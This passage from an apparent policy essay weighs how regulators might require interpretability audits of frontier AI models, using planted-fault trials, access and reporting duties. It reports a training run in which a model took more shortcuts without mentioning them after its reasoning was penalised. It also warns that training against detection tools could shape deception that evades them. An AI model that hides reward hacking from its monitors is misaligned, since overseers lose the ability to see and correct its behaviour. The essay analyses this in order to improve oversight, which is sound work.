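The 59 trials must be independent. AuditBench has 56 models but only 14 behaviours, so many of its models share a behaviour. If a verifier planted only ten kinds of fault, and a team that could recognise one kind found it every time, the test would amount to ten trials. With ten successes, we could be 95% confident only that the team could find at least 74% of such kinds (0.05 to the power 1/10 is about 0.74).

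Accidental faults may also be harder to find than planted ones, as the work of Minder and colleagues suggests. This uncertainty can matter more than the test result. Suppose, before any investigation, that the model has a 20% chance of containing one serious hidden fault. The investigators find nothing. Ignoring false alarms, the remaining chance depends on how often they detect natural faults:

- With 95% detection: (0.20 × 0.05) ÷ (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80) ≈ 1.2%
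- With 40% detection: (0.20 × 0.60) ÷ (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80) ≈ 13%

Both figures could occur even with a perfect score on planted faults. A regulator could narrow the gap by adding natural faults that developers have found in earlier models, once enough are on record.

A model may also have several faults. If it had ten, and investigators had an independent 95% chance of finding each one, they would find all ten only about 60% of the time.

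Finally, the result applies to only one version of a model. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state the conditions under which they hold and to expire automatically when those conditions change. Further training could create a fault that nobody has looked for, so under the specimen requirement the developer would have to repeat at least the sixth step after every major update.

### Training against the test

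A criterion that works as a measurement can fail once a developer uses it in training. Google's October 2026 report describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

An inspector who counted only the shortcuts the model openly discussed would have recorded a large improvement, even though the model had become harder to monitor. Google cites this case to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

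The accident involved written reasoning, which is part of a model's output, so it does not prove that activations would change in the same way. But a developer who uses an interpretability tool to penalise signs of deception during training runs a similar risk. The penalty could reduce deception, or it could favour forms of deception that the tool does not detect.

The specimen requirement might not catch this. The verifier would plant its faults after the developer had finished training, so the tools might still find all 59 but could miss a fault the model already had, because training had shaped that fault to avoid detection by them. The developer should therefore have to disclose whether it used any of its inspection tools in training, and investigators should have some tools that the developer did not use in training.

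The European code already deals with part of the problem. Signatories promise not to train models on the inputs or outputs of outside evaluators' test runs without express permission. They must also describe the limits of their safety measures. One such limit listed in the code is that training on examples of bad behaviour can make later instances harder to identify.

### The case for binding requirements

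Supporters of binding rules argue that companies should not decide how closely anyone inspects their models. Under ARI's plan, developers would have to meet federal safety standards, and the government would carry out the main examination. Accredited private verifiers would help, and in the final phase the government would assign one to each area of risk so that developers could not choose a lenient one. Brad Carson, ARI's president, compares AI developers with car makers, banks and drug companies, which already follow federal rules.

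ARI's plan does not depend on interpretability, but Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, want developers to design models so that auditors can trace an output to the internal parts that caused it. They think legal mandates, outside audits and public benchmarks could give companies a commercial reason to do this. Orgad and colleagues argue that interpretability is necessary to fully establish what a model is trying to achieve, but their argument concerns research priorities and they do not propose a law.

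Evidence from Anthropic strengthens the argument against relying on behaviour alone. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If so, a model that behaves well in the situations its developer tested may behave differently in others.

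This is a good reason to look for evidence beyond behavioural tests, but it does not show that interpretability can supply it. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that mechanistic methods are laborious and do not yet scale to frontier models. They also warn of "explanation theater", in which a persuasive account of a model's workings gives auditors false confidence. A mandate could make this more common if it required companies to produce an account even when they had no reliable one.

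The case for mandatory access is stronger than the case for a mandatory pass mark. With access, auditors can use whichever method works best and can report that a method found nothing useful. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to give verifiers the "systems" and information reasonably necessary for their work, and would require verifiers to report any material limits on their access. Lawmakers could prevent a likely dispute by stating that "systems" includes activations and model versions without safeguards.

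### The case for reporting duties

A developer cannot satisfy a duty to report by training a model to look good on one measure. Such a duty also suits a field in which methods change quickly. A regulator could ask which interpretability methods a developer used, what it found, which faults it missed and whether it had used the same tools in training. This information is valuable because other developers can learn from mistakes, as they can from Google's report on its training accident.

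OpenAI's proposals lean toward this approach, but they go beyond reporting. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the company's June 2026 blueprint would turn the state frontier laws into a national standard, override the states, and strengthen CAISI as the government's main evaluator of frontier models. OpenAI later asked Congress for clear incident-reporting rules and for obligations proportionate to a model's capabilities and risks. It wants the requirements to apply only to a handful of well-resourced laboratories.

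The weakness of a reporting duty is that someone has to define which incidents count. According to Goyal and colleagues, the breach of Hugging Face did not trigger mandatory reporting under SB 53 because the law defines critical safety incidents narrowly. The FRONTIER Act's definition includes loss of control of a model, though developers could still dispute what that covers. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that, after the breach, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pressed for new language on containing models.

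A developer can also comply with a reporting duty by saying very little, as many vendors did on the GovAI Coalition's fact sheets. It would help if the regulator asked specific questions, such as how many planted faults the developer's team looked for and how many it found, instead of asking for a general description of its use of interpretability. The regulator would still need to check a sample of the answers.

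### The case for waiting

A third position is that governments should first pay for better methods. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* argues that progress in interpretability could remove obstacles to the safe use of advanced AI. DARPA's AI Forge is one attempt to produce such methods. The draft Great American AI Act would have had CAISI develop voluntary guidelines, which are easier to correct than a statute.

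Orgad and colleagues give technical reasons for caution. Many studies use small models and simplified tasks, such as predicting a single word, so their findings may not hold when a model writes a long answer. Most methods also need direct access to weights and activations, which outside researchers seldom have for the most capable models. They cite a benchmark for steering language models in which rewording the prompt or training the model further often worked better than interpretability methods.

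Brundage and colleagues also recommend research and pilot projects before anyone relies on their two highest levels of assurance, but they propose starting audits now at the levels that are already feasible. A regulator can likewise postpone a pass mark without postponing access, disclosure or trials.

If regulators waited for better methods, developers would continue to release more capable models, and without a legal duty to provide access, outside researchers could test their tools on frontier models only with each company's consent. A regulator could instead require the largest developers to run planted-fault trials now and publish the number of faults, hits and false alarms, without making release depend on the score. Two or three years of results would show what detection rate is achievable and whether success on planted faults predicts the discovery of natural ones. The regulator could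 set a pass mark if success is predictive, but otherwise a pass mark of 95% would mainly reward developers for finding the faults the verifier planted.
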